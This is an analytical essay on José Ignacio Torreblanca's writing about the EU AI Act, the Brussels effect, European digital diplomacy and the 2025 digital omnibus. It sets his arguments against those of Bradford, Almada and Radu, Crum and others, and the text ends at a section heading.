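# José Ignacio Torreblanca on the EU AI Act and regulation as a source of European power

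## Torreblanca, the EU AI Act and the "Brussels effect"

José Ignacio Torreblanca is a Spanish political scientist who writes on technology and power in international politics. He is a senior lecturer at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, where he teaches courses on the European Union. From 2008 to 2025 he was the founding director of the Madrid office of the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. He is now a distinguished policy fellow in ECFR's geoeconomics and technology programme, where he runs a project on defending the EU from "technological coercion", the use of a country's dependence on foreign technology to force changes in its policy. He has written a weekly column in *El Mundo* since 2018 and was previously opinion editor of *El País*.

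Much of Torreblanca's recent work concerns the popular idea that the EU has power over technology because it writes the rules for a market that few companies can afford to leave. The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford named this idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). European institutions hoped to repeat the effect with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, still suggests in *Artificial intelligence act* that the law "could set a global standard", as the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), did. Torreblanca usually treats the AI Act as one part of a wider digital rulebook, alongside the GDPR, the Digital Services Act (duties of online platforms) and the Digital Markets Act (competition rules for the largest platforms).

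### How the Brussels effect works

A foreign firm that wants European customers has to meet European rules. Once it has paid to comply, it may find one version of its product cheaper to run than two, in which case customers in Chicago or Seoul also get the European version. This Brussels effect requires no treaty and no threat against other governments. *Exporting Standards* (Bradford, 2014) sets out five conditions for it, all of which must hold.

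The regulating power needs a large market, but its influence over a firm depends on how much of the firm's business is there. American carmakers sold virtually no cars in Europe, so the EU's rules on scrapped vehicles barely affected them, while Korean and Japanese carmakers sold many there and adapted. The regulator also needs what Bradford calls regulatory capacity, which is the expertise to write workable rules and the authority to punish firms that break them, as a last resort by shutting them out of the market. It must also want strict rules, since a firm that meets the strictest standard will usually satisfy the laxer ones. Until the 1980s, the United States was the strict regulator in consumer and environmental matters. Finally, the rules must target something that cannot move away. A tax on financial transactions can drive trading to another city, but food safety rules cover what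 people eat in Europe, and consumers will not leave to avoid them.

These four conditions only give the EU control over what firms do in Europe. For a rule to spread further, the product or conduct must also be hard to split by region, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. Sometimes the law makes splitting impossible. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the merger could not go ahead even though the American authorities had cleared it, because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. Sometimes the reason is cost, as when Dow Chemical announced that it would bring all its production into line with the EU's chemicals law. Sometimes it is technical, as when Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe and changed its practices worldwide. Where splitting is easy, firms can follow the EU's rule only in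 Europe. Film distributors, for example, put region codes on DVDs, and a multinational can pay a different minimum wage in every country.

The Brussels effect is de facto when firms spread an EU rule by choice, and de jure when other states write EU-style rules into their own law. In the original theory, the first leads to the second because exporters that already comply lobby their governments to impose the same costs on domestic rivals. Bradford (2021), interviewed for *The European Union in a globalised world*, added other routes to de jure adoption. For example, EU laws are detailed and exist in many languages, so a small administration can adapt them easily. There is little evidence for the lobbying route. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), who applied the theory to the draft AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, knew of only one reported case in which lobbying had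 spread an EU rule this way.

Bradford regards the Brussels effect as largely an accident. The EU wrote rules to build its own single market, and they spread abroad through trade. If she is right, European influence does not depend on European diplomacy, a conclusion Torreblanca has never been comfortable with.

### Privacy as the model case

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, fits the conditions well. It protects anyone physically in the EU, wherever the company handling their data is based, so a website on another continent has to comply unless it deliberately keeps European visitors out. That enlarges the market the law governs, and users do not move abroad to escape a privacy law. The GDPR also improved the EU's regulatory capacity because it applies directly and in one text across the Union, whereas each member state wrote its own version of the rules under the previous law, a 1995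 directive. Its demands are strict. For instance, people can have their data erased and can ask for meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions.

On divisibility, Siegmann and Anderljung note that collecting and storing data are among the earliest steps in making a digital service, so a company that wants two privacy standards has to fork its systems near the start and maintain both branches. Compliance is also mostly a fixed cost. Once a firm has redesigned its systems for Europeans, extending the design to everyone else costs little.

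Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, and multinational clients pressed Australian software firms with no European customers to do the same. Governments had been copying European privacy law since well before 2018. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2012 study by the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, which found that 19 of 33 data protection laws outside Europe contained at least seven of the ten features distinctive to the 1995 directive. The EU also offered countries a reward. Its executive, the European Commission, can declare a country's privacy protection "adequate", which allows personal data to flow there without further safeguards. Japan raised its standards and obtained such a decision.

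Even so, the model case is more complicated than its reputation suggests. In January 2021 WhatsApp introduced a compulsory privacy update but applied some of its most criticised parts only to users outside Europe, so a big platform can set different privacy standards for different regions when it sees a reason to. Some scholars also credit part of the spread of European-style privacy laws to a 1981 convention of the Council of Europe, a separate body with more members than the EU, and call this a "Strasbourg effect".

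### The AI Act in outline

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The member states settled their position in December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after three days of talks. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The law entered into force on 1 August 2024.

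The AI Act takes the form of a product safety law. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and Almada and Radu (2024) explain in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that the treaties give it a general power to harmonise market rules but none to legislate for fundamental rights as such. The drafters therefore put the protection of rights into the kind of framework the EU uses for the safety of goods.

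The European Commission describes four levels of risk. At the top are uses that the Act bans, among them social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. Below them come high-risk systems. These include AI that sorts job applications, marks exams, scores borrowers or assists judges and border officials, as well as safety components in products such as surgical robots. Before selling such a system, the provider must:

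- assess and reduce its risks, and use good-quality data
- keep logs and technical documentation, and give clear information to the "deployer" (the organisation that uses the system)
- make human oversight possible, and reach a high level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Providers mostly check for themselves whether they meet these requirements. The next level requires disclosure. People should know when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes need a label. Everything else, from spam filters to video games, faces no new rules. The high-risk category takes up 44 of the Act's 113 articles, but estimates at the time Siegmann and Anderljung wrote put it at only 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market.

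This scheme sorts AI by intended use, which works badly for a model that has no single use. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, in the middle of the negotiations, so legislators added separate rules for "general-purpose AI models", the kind behind chatbots. All providers of these models must document them and publish information about them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act for now identifies by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations (Crum 2025, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*). Providers must test these models, reduce the risks they find and track serious incidents. A new AI Office inside the Commission supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities handle most high-risk systems.

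The AI Act's scope clause, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, covers anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers in other countries if the system's output "is used in the Union". An American company that ranks job applicants on a server in Texas for an employer in Madrid would therefore be covered. The law exempts military and national security systems, as well as research before release.

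Under the original timetable in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the bans applied from February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models from August 2025 and most of the other rules from August 2026. High-risk systems built into regulated products had until August 2027. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties.

### Does AI meet the conditions as privacy did?

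The EU mostly meets the market-size condition for a Brussels effect in AI. Almada and Radu think large providers are unlikely to give up hundreds of millions of well-off consumers, and the EU is also a big buyer of AI for business and government. The carmaker example still applies, though. Crum observes that some AI developers, such as Palantir, depend heavily on public clients, and a firm that earns its money from its own government has less to lose by forgoing the EU market.

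The EU's capacity to regulate AI is harder to judge. It convened an expert group before it drafted the Act, hired specialists and could draw on decades of experience with product safety. But nobody had experience with AI comparable to what European privacy regulators had gained since long before the GDPR, so the Act's requirements are abstract. Private standards bodies are to fill in the detail for high-risk systems, and AI companies help to draw up the codes of practice for general-purpose models. Crum concludes that on AI the EU is less a global rule-setter than one of several regulators, each trying out an approach and borrowing from the others. Political scientists call this "experimentalist governance".

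The Act's bans, high-risk duties and rules for systemic-risk models go further than most countries' law did when Almada and Radu wrote in early 2024, but it demands little or nothing of the great majority of systems. The GDPR, by contrast, applies to personal data in general. The Act's legal basis creates a further weakness, because states that can legislate directly on rights may require things that a product safety law leaves out. Compliance with EU rules would then no longer guarantee compliance elsewhere.

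European users of AI are as immobile as European users of social networks, but suppliers can avoid the Act more easily. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some to launch elsewhere first and come to Europe later or not at all. Providers can also declare that a system in a listed high-risk area poses no high risk in practice, and Almada and Radu point out that no authority has to approve that decision. Providers of general-purpose models have less scope to avoid the rules, because the classification of these models depends on computing thresholds or a Commission decision.

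Crum disagrees with Almada and Radu about how easily companies can make separate versions of AI products for different markets. Crum argues that AI applications are easy to split by market because they lack the network effects of a social platform, customers can swap one model for another, and developers already tailor many smartphone apps to particular countries. Almada and Radu focus on the largest models, which underlie many of these applications. Only a few companies can afford to train them, thousands of smaller firms build on them, and a separate European version may cost more than it saves.

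These positions are more compatible than they look, because some concern how a model is made and others how it is used. A developer that has tested and documented a model for the EU has done that work no matter who uses the model afterwards. But a firm can add a label or consent screen, or block a feature, in Spain and not in Texas. The de facto effect should therefore be stronger for duties on making a model than for duties on using it. The bans should have very little effect outside the EU, since a company can go on selling a forbidden system wherever it is legal. For products in between, Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect likely for medical devices and some systems for managing workers, and less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Technology may also weaken the effect over time. Bradford herself listed geo-blocking, which varies a service by the user's location,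 among the threats to it.

Early evidence on company behaviour is suggestive at best. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU, most often in the United States. This shows that foreign firms take the law seriously, but not that they apply it to customers outside Europe, which a Brussels effect requires.

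The AI Act seems to give foreign governments less reason to adopt similar rules than EU privacy law did. The draft Act contained nothing like the adequacy decisions that rewarded Japan. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) expects the Act to influence other countries, but less than the GDPR did, partly because many states lack the expertise to run such a system and partly because some, especially the United States, now actively resist it.

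All five conditions have to hold in a market supplied largely by foreign companies. Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) reports that American companies hold 70 percent of Europe's cloud computing market and European ones 15 percent. The EU produces less than a tenth of the world's semiconductors, and only four of the 50 largest technology companies are European. In Bradford's theory this is no handicap, because importing markets set global standards. But a buyer's power depends on being able to refuse to buy. Regulatory capacity in Bradford's sense depends on the threat to exclude a supplier, and that threat loses much of its force if European banks, hospitals and ministries cannot work without the supplier.

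In its summary of one of Torreblanca's publications, ECFR uses a football metaphor: "Referees do not win the game". Throughout his work, Torreblanca asks whether a bloc that makes few of the leading products can keep power over them by writing the rules.

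## 2021 to 2024: the AI Act as a means of global influence, and its limits

The line about referees predates the AI Act. It comes from the summary of Carla Hobbs's *Europe’s Digital Sovereignty* (2020), an ECFR essay collection, where it follows a call for the EU to become a technology superpower in its own right. Torreblanca contributed an essay on disinformation and co-edited the Spanish edition, according to his UNED staff page, *Jose Ignacio Torreblanca Paya*. The collection was more hopeful about rules than the line suggests. In his introduction, Jeremy Shapiro called regulatory power the EU's clearest opportunity in technology. He reported that two contributors saw chances to use it, Ulrike Franke on AI and Torreblanca on online content.

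The Commission proposed the AI Act nine months later. Franke and Torreblanca then co-wrote ECFR's *Geo-tech politics* (2021), the fullest statement of why Torreblanca thought Europe was right to regulate AI early.

### The case for regulating first

Franke and Torreblanca assume that someone will set the rules for AI whatever the EU does. Private firms and others were already drafting ethical codes, and if the EU waited, it would have to follow standards it had not helped to write. Standards are also expensive to change once they are in use, so those who start late tend to keep following rules set by others.

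They add two commercial arguments. People who trust AI systems to be lawful and unbiased will use them more, which should help the economy. And if Europe becomes known for the most demanding rules, "AI made in Europe" could become a mark of quality that customers elsewhere look for. The best outcome, in their view, would be for other countries to adopt the rules too, so that AI systems would reflect European ideals wherever they came from.

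The point about latecomers is sound for technical standards, since equipment built to different protocols may not work together. It is weaker for a law like the AI Act, because nothing stops working if Japan regulates AI differently from Germany. Trust could plausibly lead to wider use, but Franke and Torreblanca give no data for this expectation. The "made in Europe" argument also faces the difficulty that an American model on the European market has to meet the same requirements as a French one, and its maker can advertise its compliance just as well.

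### Why the rules needed a foreign policy

Franke and Torreblanca's main complaint was that European leaders talked about the Brussels effect as "an almost magical occurrence" and gave little thought to what European rules did to other countries. They saw this as an old habit. The EU designed its farm subsidies to balance French and German interests, but the subsidies had huge effects on the rest of the world. It also did not fully foresee the geopolitical consequences of its association agreement with Ukraine, or the global reach of the GDPR. Making policy inside the EU is so complicated, they argued, that it leaves little time to think about outsiders, who often have to comply with rules they dislike, find costly and had no part in writing.

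Bradford's theory treats this lack of consent as a strength, since the EU gets its way without negotiating. Franke and Torreblanca thought this approach would not work so smoothly again. They wrote that the GDPR spread when technology was "still under the geopolitical radar". By 2021, governments and companies understood that rules were a form of power, and they would probably push back. In *The Brussels Effect, European Regulatory Power and Political Capital*, Bendiek and Stuerzer (2023) studied issues on the agenda of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum set up in 2021, and concluded that the EU's power to spread its norms does not come from market size alone.

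The remedy proposed in 2021 was a "tech compact" with friendly countries. The EU would give countries that met its standards on data flows, privacy and AI better access to its market for digital services. It would also help their governments and parliaments write similar laws, and guarantee funding for their networks. The market-access offer is the most interesting part because it would have rewarded foreign governments for following EU rules on AI, as adequacy decisions do for privacy.

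Torreblanca developed the idea with Julian Ringhof in ECFR's *The geopolitics of technology* (May 2022), which called for a full strategy of digital diplomacy. The Danish and Spanish foreign ministries supported the project, and Denmark was at the time the most prominent of the governments pressing for such a strategy. Ringhof and Torreblanca gave the strategy three aims: to promote human rights in technology, to make the EU and its partners more secure, and to keep digital markets open. On AI they proposed that the EU should:

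- weigh the effects of the AI Act on other countries while the text was still under negotiation
- pay for help to governments and parliaments that wanted ethical standards for AI, and for civil society groups working on digital rights
- seek a worldwide ban on social scoring and predictive policing, and limits on biometric surveillance

The proposal for a worldwide ban addresses a gap in the Brussels effect. Market pressure does almost nothing to spread the EU's bans, so other countries will have them only if their governments agree to them.

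Ringhof and Torreblanca also wanted the EU to work more closely with the United States. They thought the American and European approaches to regulation were different but "not antagonistic", and suggested using the Trade and Technology Council to bring them closer, perhaps with Japan or South Korea as members. For poorer countries, they wanted an alternative to China's Digital Silk Road, which offers loans for networks built with Chinese equipment. By then, China had exported surveillance technology to more than 60 countries, and Chinese companies had written every proposal on surveillance standards that the UN's telecommunications agency received between 2016 and 2019. The EU's answer was the Global Gateway, an investment programme announced in December 2021. Ringhof and Torreblanca wanted its packages to include a commitment to move towards European rules and standards.

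They acknowledged that the EU had few resources for this. They interviewed heads of EU delegations, the Union's embassies, and found that staff dealt with digital questions reactively, with little expertise and little support from Brussels. Only a few delegations could call on a digital specialist.

The 2022 paper was more optimistic than its predecessor about the global influence of EU digital laws. Franke and Torreblanca had doubted that the GDPR's success would repeat itself, whereas Ringhof and Torreblanca thought the new laws on platforms, data and AI could have similar global effects. Both papers nonetheless said that Europe could not just wait for this to happen.

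### Doubts in 2023

The Council adopted its first conclusions on digital diplomacy in July 2022. *Democracy-Affirming Technologies* (2023), from the IE Center for the Governance of Change, included a progress report by Tyson Barker on the Trade and Technology Council (TTC). The TTC had worked well on export controls against Russia, where the contacts it had built up saved an estimated six to eight weeks. On AI, the EU and the US had agreed a roadmap for common terms and for tools to measure risk, but it did not change either side's laws or policies. The joint effort to compete with Chinese investment had produced projects in Jamaica and Kenya, and Barker thought the rhetoric did not match these modest results.

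Torreblanca wrote another chapter in the same volume, "The EU: a force for (digital) good?". Most of it concerns disinformation, but it also contains his first sustained doubts about European rules as a model. He accepts that the EU is a "de facto regulatory superpower" and the most densely regulated digital space in the world, but asks whether relying on the Brussels effect would be enough, or even credible. He worries about a "Galapagos effect", in which European rules evolve so far from everyone else's that the EU can no longer deal with anyone. Even good standards will not spread if they are too costly for other countries to meet.

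This seems to conflict with Bradford's theory, which counts strictness as a condition of success, but the two claims are about different actors. A strict rule suits a multinational that wants one product for every market, but is much less attractive to a government that would have to hire inspectors to enforce it. Strictness could therefore help the AI Act spread among companies while making states less likely to copy it.

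In 2023 Torreblanca proposed a "digital Bretton Woods", named after the 1944 conference that designed the post-war monetary system. Democracies would agree on a common framework for governing technology, knowing that China and Russia would stay out. He thought the plan needed American agreement, but saw that US politics was so polarised that any commitment might be reversed. It also needed countries such as India and Brazil, many of which regarded the multilateral order as a Western device for keeping power. He concluded that the EU should start alone and invite others in once they could see the benefits. This is a sensible fallback, but it is close to his original position, in which Europe legislates first and hopes that others will follow.

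### The "global influence dilemma"

By autumn 2024 the AI Act was law, and Torreblanca's tone had changed. In October, just before a new Commission took office, he and Giorgos Verdi published the ECFR policy brief *Control-Alt-Deliver*. It sets out three dilemmas, on innovation, economic security and global influence, and the AI Act is central to the third. Torreblanca and Verdi ask how Europe can keep setting standards now that powers compete over technology. They describe the Brussels effect as in many respects "more an artefact of the recent past than a description of today's realities".

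Their first piece of evidence is that the Act "has not even been popular in the wider West". The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan had all chosen other approaches in the hope of encouraging innovation. Torreblanca and Verdi expected more countries to do the same, some because they shared that aim and others because they lacked the resources to run such a complex system. Still others might lean towards the Chinese model. A year earlier, Arnal and Jorge (2023) had already predicted in *Inteligencia artificial (i)*, written for the Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, that the Brussels effect would be smaller for AI. They expected competition from undemocratic models of regulation, agreements among small groups of countries, and places with no rules.

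The second piece of evidence was that Meta and Apple had held back some new products and AI systems from the EU. Torreblanca and Verdi put this down to uncertainty about the rules and feared a "two-tier transatlantic digital market". Holding products back divides the market, and it undermines the assumption that the European market is too valuable for companies to avoid. But it is weak evidence about the AI Act in particular, because none of the Act's duties applied in October 2024 and Torreblanca and Verdi blame EU regulation in general. They also say that some of the firms were waiting until they understood the rules, so those firms had delayed their launches rather than decided to leave.

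Torreblanca and Verdi still wanted to keep the best of the Brussels effect, which they called one of the great recent successes of the European project. They proposed that the European Council, where the heads of government meet, should appoint an ambassador-at-large for digital affairs. The EU already had a technology envoy in San Francisco, but the envoy's job was mainly to keep in touch with American companies. The new ambassador would lead a corps of digital attachés in EU delegations around the world, who would help partner countries with everything from infrastructure to developing language models. An international digital strategy would coordinate the work of the many departments involved.

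They also wanted to renew the Global Gateway, which was meant to mobilise up to €300 billion for digital and other infrastructure. In April 2024, a leaked internal review had described its efforts as "spread too thinly". Nearly all the Gateway's main digital projects were about connectivity, with very little for AI or semiconductors. Torreblanca and Verdi warned that China could install advanced surveillance technology on basic networks that Europe had paid for.

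How much this diplomacy could achieve for the AI Act depends on why countries reject the law. Attachés and funding could make a real difference to a government that likes the European approach but cannot afford the experts. Ambassadors are unlikely to persuade a government that thinks strict rules will drive AI companies away, especially while many Europeans are saying the same thing. The American, British and Japanese objections that Torreblanca and Verdi cite are of this second kind.

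The EU adopted an international digital strategy in 2025. According to Digital Watch's *Europe’s new digital diplomacy*, the strategy moved the emphasis from exporting European rules to security and competitiveness, with plans for submarine cables, "AI factories" and resilient supply chains. This partly meets Torreblanca's demand that technology policy should serve geopolitical interests. It also suggests that the EU now expects its rules to have less influence abroad.

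### Who has copied the AI Act?

Torreblanca and Verdi's forecast about governments has held up fairly well. Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, surveyed other countries' AI laws in 2025 and found that few had imitated the Act. Australia and New Zealand were relying on existing law, and the United Kingdom was relying on guidance for each sector. Japan preferred voluntary frameworks, and Singapore preferred what it called flexible governance. Norway was adopting the Act, but as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts most EU single-market law anyway, so this is weak evidence of the Act's appeal.

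Among the large economies, Brazil came closest to adopting a law like the AI Act. A 2023 bill sorts AI systems into excessive, high and lower risk, much as the EU does. The Senate passed it in late 2024, after industry had weakened some of the high-risk provisions, and it was before the lower house when Bologa wrote. Canada had been working on a comparable law since 2022. Bologa still counted it as pending, but the bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

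South Korea borrowed the vocabulary of the AI Act without most of its content. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, also refers to risk and transparency, but developers of "high-impact" systems only have to file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. The law has no equivalent of the EU's bans. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about €21,000. For the most serious breaches, the EU can fine a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, which is €700 million for a company with sales of €10 billion. South Korea also paired its rules with tax breaks and research money for national AI companies.

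Peru is an exception to Torreblanca and Verdi's assumption that countries short of resources would avoid European-style rules. It had two AI laws along European lines and another seventeen bills, but analysts doubted that it had the capacity to enforce them. Almada and Radu thought a lack of expertise could lead a small administration either to choose something simpler or to let the EU do the difficult drafting for it. Peru appears to have let the EU do the drafting. Copying a law takes few resources, so the shortage becomes a problem later, when the law has to be applied.

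Bologa gives several reasons why so few have followed. Ugo Pagallo, a legal scholar in Turin, finds the Act confusing because it combines product safety checks, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes in a single statute. The EU also legislated before the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe had finished their own work on AI, a drawback of the early start that Franke and Torreblanca had recommended. The third reason is the cost of complying before a product goes on sale. Bologa overstates this cost when she writes that start-ups must pay auditors before they launch anything. Most AI systems face no such duty, and most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves. Foreign legislators may, however, be reacting more to the Act's reputation than to its text.

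All this concerns the de jure effect, in which governments copy European laws. It is very little evidence about the de facto effect, in which companies apply European rules worldwide, as they can whatever their own governments decide. The de facto effect could therefore be strong even though Washington, London and Tokyo have refused to copy the AI Act. Torreblanca and Verdi do not separate the two effects clearly, and their verdict on the Brussels effect is better supported for governments than for firms.

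Because of the postponement, companies have not yet had to decide whether to extend the high-risk duties to customers outside Europe, so there is still no evidence of what they will do. The rules for general-purpose models, which already apply, are a better test for now. Bologa conceded that the Act could still spread through the market if a few large companies built to EU specifications and passed the requirements on to their suppliers. She also thought that a serious accident might lead governments to look for a ready-made law.

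### Would exporting the Act export European values?

Torreblanca's papers from these years assume that European values spread with European rules. Almada and Radu dispute this. They expected the AI Act to have a limited Brussels effect and thought that the spread of its rules could itself weaken the protection of fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law. They call this the "Brussels side-effect".

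Their argument begins with the Act's form as product safety law, which measures a risk by multiplying the likelihood of a harm by its severity. This works for a surgical robot that may cut in the wrong place, but works badly for harms that nobody can quantify, or that build up from many small acts, none of them serious alone. Providers and private standards bodies also decide in practice what protecting a right means, usually in technical discussions closed to the public.

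Almada and Radu expect that if companies apply the Act worldwide, customers and officials will take compliance as proof that a system respects people's rights, because Europe has a reputation for strictness. Developers would then pay less attention to anything the Act's checklist leaves out. If governments copy the Act, they also copy a form that the EU chose because of limits in its own treaties. Brazil and Canada face no such limits and could protect fundamental rights directly.

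The strength of this objection depends on what a country would otherwise have done. A state that drops a good law on rights to copy the AI Act may well be worse off. But the countries in Bologa's survey that rejected the Act mostly chose voluntary guidance or existing law, and even imperfect binding duties could give more protection than these. Since few countries have copied the Act, it has probably done little damage through other countries' legislation so far.

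Almada and Radu's most troubling example is the EU's part in negotiating a convention on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states. The convention's draft of December 2023 set out principles such as equality, dignity and privacy for all the AI systems it covered, whatever their level of risk, and could have made up for some of the AI Act's gaps. In November 2022 the EU's governments had authorised the Commission to negotiate on the Union's behalf. Its draft instructions were to press for a risk-based text fully compatible with the Act, with an important role for technical standards. Almada and Radu feared that the convention would lose much of its value as a result. Torreblanca had been asking for this kind of active diplomacy on behalf of European rules since 2021, but in their view the EU was using it to protect its law at the expense of the rights the law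 was supposed to serve.

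## 2024 to 2026: the dispute over regulation and competitiveness

While Torreblanca was asking whether other countries would follow European rules, many Europeans questioned whether their economy could stay competitive under them. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank and prime minister of Italy, delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission had requested. He wrote that innovative companies trying to grow in Europe run into "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" at every stage. The EU had adopted 93 laws on digital matters and technology between 2019 and 2024. Draghi and others argued that these laws either slowed innovators down or made it harder for new firms to enter the market.

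### The "innovation dilemma"

Torreblanca and Verdi answered a month later in their ECFR brief, where innovation is the first of the three dilemmas. Light rules may attract investment, but they may leave people's rights unprotected, and Europe may lose its reputation for ethical leadership. They accept that the EU is behind. Its share of the world market for information and communications technology fell from 21.8 percent in 2013 to 11.3 percent in 2022. Only 3 percent of the world's AI "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) came from the EU, and close to 30 percent of the unicorns founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 had moved away, mostly to the United States. Europe was also slow to adopt technology invented elsewhere. If the trends of 2024 continued, 20 percent of European businesses would be using AI by 2030, against an EU target of 75 percent.

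They dispute the cause. Following Bradford and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, they argue that a rule's effect on innovation depends on the kind of rule. Prescriptive rules can hold innovation back, but general rules for the business environment can encourage investment by making deals cheaper and reducing uncertainty. They suspect that America's lead in digital giants owes more to Europe's fragmented market than to recent laws such as the AI Act. Europe's capital markets are also fragmented, and about €300 billion of European savings went to the United States every year. American AI firms had received $335 billion, while two of the most promising European ones, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had "both struggled to raise $500m".

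The distinction between kinds of rule is useful, but it does not obviously help the case for the AI Act. Torreblanca and Verdi never say which kind the Act is. Its requirements for high-risk systems, which include logs, technical files and risk assessments, look fairly prescriptive. The Act could still reduce uncertainty by giving companies one law for the whole Union, provided that national authorities all interpret it the same way.

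### What the figures can and cannot show

The investment figures are from 2024 and overstate the contrast. The $335 billion matches Stanford University's count of private investment in all American AI companies from 2013 to 2023, while the European figure covers two firms. Mistral had already raised €600 million in a single round in June 2024, and it raised another €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. The American lead is still real, since Stanford put private investment in American AI at $109 billion for 2024 alone.

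These numbers do not show why Europe is behind. The fall in market share was measured up to 2022, two years before the AI Act became law, which counts against blaming the Act. The GDPR had applied for only about the last four of those nine years. But the numbers do not prove Torreblanca and Verdi's explanation either. Savings may flow to America because American companies earn more, in which case limited European funding is partly a result of the gap.

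Their evidence on talent is weaker still. They warn that the EU could be short of 8 million technology specialists by 2030, but they report that about 8,400 American tech workers moved to Europe in 2023 and 8,300 Europeans moved to the United States. The shortage looks more like a failure to train enough people than a loss of workers to the United States.

Draghi and Torreblanca are closer than they appear in the public debate, and disagree mainly over what to fix first. As Torreblanca acknowledges, Draghi's report analyses the divided internal market and the shortage of capital at length. "Inconsistent" rules also fragment the market, because a company facing 27 readings of one law has much the same problem as one facing 27 laws.

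Torreblanca and Verdi first call for a capital markets union, which would let savings move across the EU as easily as goods do, and for fewer legal limits on what pension and insurance funds may invest in. Those funds hold €13 trillion. They also want to make it easier for companies to list their shares across borders. On regulation, they ask the EU to harmonise its technology rules, look for duplication, and press governments to set up "sandboxes", where a firm can test a product under a regulator's supervision before it has to comply fully.

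They also want more institutes that help ordinary companies adopt new technology, on the model of Germany's Fraunhofer and France's Carnot institutes, because the EU's network of digital innovation hubs has disappointed. This is probably their most practical suggestion for AI, because a Fraunhofer engineer can show a machine-tool maker in Bavaria how to benefit from a language model that somebody else trained, even if Europe attracts less capital than its competitors.

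### The digital omnibus

The Commission started with the rules. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had told her commissioners to cut administrative burdens by at least 25 percent, and by 35 percent for small and medium-sized firms. On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the digital omnibus, a package with two draft laws.

One draft would amend the GDPR and several laws on data and cybersecurity. It would narrow the definition of personal data, so that records that use codes instead of names might fall outside the GDPR if the company holding them could not realistically identify anyone. It would also let organisations refuse more of people's requests to see their data and make it easier to use personal data to train AI.

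The other draft, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would amend the AI Act. Its main proposals were to:

- start the high-risk duties only when technical standards or other guidance were ready, with a final date in any case
- drop companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI, and ask governments and the Commission to promote such "AI literacy" instead
- stop requiring providers to register a system in a high-risk area if they had concluded that it posed no high risk
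- put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and of AI inside the largest platforms and search engines

The Commission gave practical reasons for the delay. The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that would supervise those companies.

### Torreblanca's case against it

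Torreblanca replied within weeks in *Thrown under the omnibus*, an ECFR commentary funded by Luminate Projects Limited. Luminate, a foundation created by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, supports groups that want tighter control of large technology companies. The funding is relevant, especially because the commentary complains about the other side's lobbying power, but it does not make the arguments wrong.

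Torreblanca accepts that European firms face overlapping duties that take up time and money, and says that removing these "should be welcomed". He objects that the Commission went further and thereby endorsed the American complaint that Europe lags because it regulates too much. The structural problems identified in Draghi's report had meanwhile received much less attention. His example is the "28th regime", a single code under which a firm could operate across the EU instead of under 27 national ones, which was "nowhere to be seen". He adds that competition authorities on both sides of the Atlantic have repeatedly found that the market power of a few American companies stifles innovation. If so, rules that limit this power should help new firms.

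Torreblanca also thinks the omnibus weakens the European model's appeal abroad, which comes from putting rights and social goals ahead of commercial interests. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons he and Verdi gave a year earlier for predicting that countries would not copy the AI Act, since a simpler Act might suit those countries better. His point is stronger for campaigners and legislators who already admire European law, because they would find it harder to recommend a standard that Europe itself was relaxing.

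The commentary is most persuasive on enforcement. Torreblanca argues that the EU's real weakness is its failure to apply its existing rules, and that it cannot know which ones to simplify until it has enforced them. Under the GDPR, a company active across the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its European base. For many American companies that country is Ireland, which in his view treats them more favourably. Ireland's regulator did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after its European counterparts overruled its decision not to impose a fine.

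Torreblanca describes enforcement of the Digital Services Act as slow and inconsistent across member states, which lets X, Meta and TikTok escape accountability for spreading polarising content or exposing children to harm. Differences between member states explain only part of this, because the Commission supervises the largest platforms. It issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, in December 2025. The Digital Markets Act gives the Commission strong powers of investigation, but Torreblanca argues that political caution has held back enforcement, above all in cases involving American companies.

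### Did he describe the package accurately?

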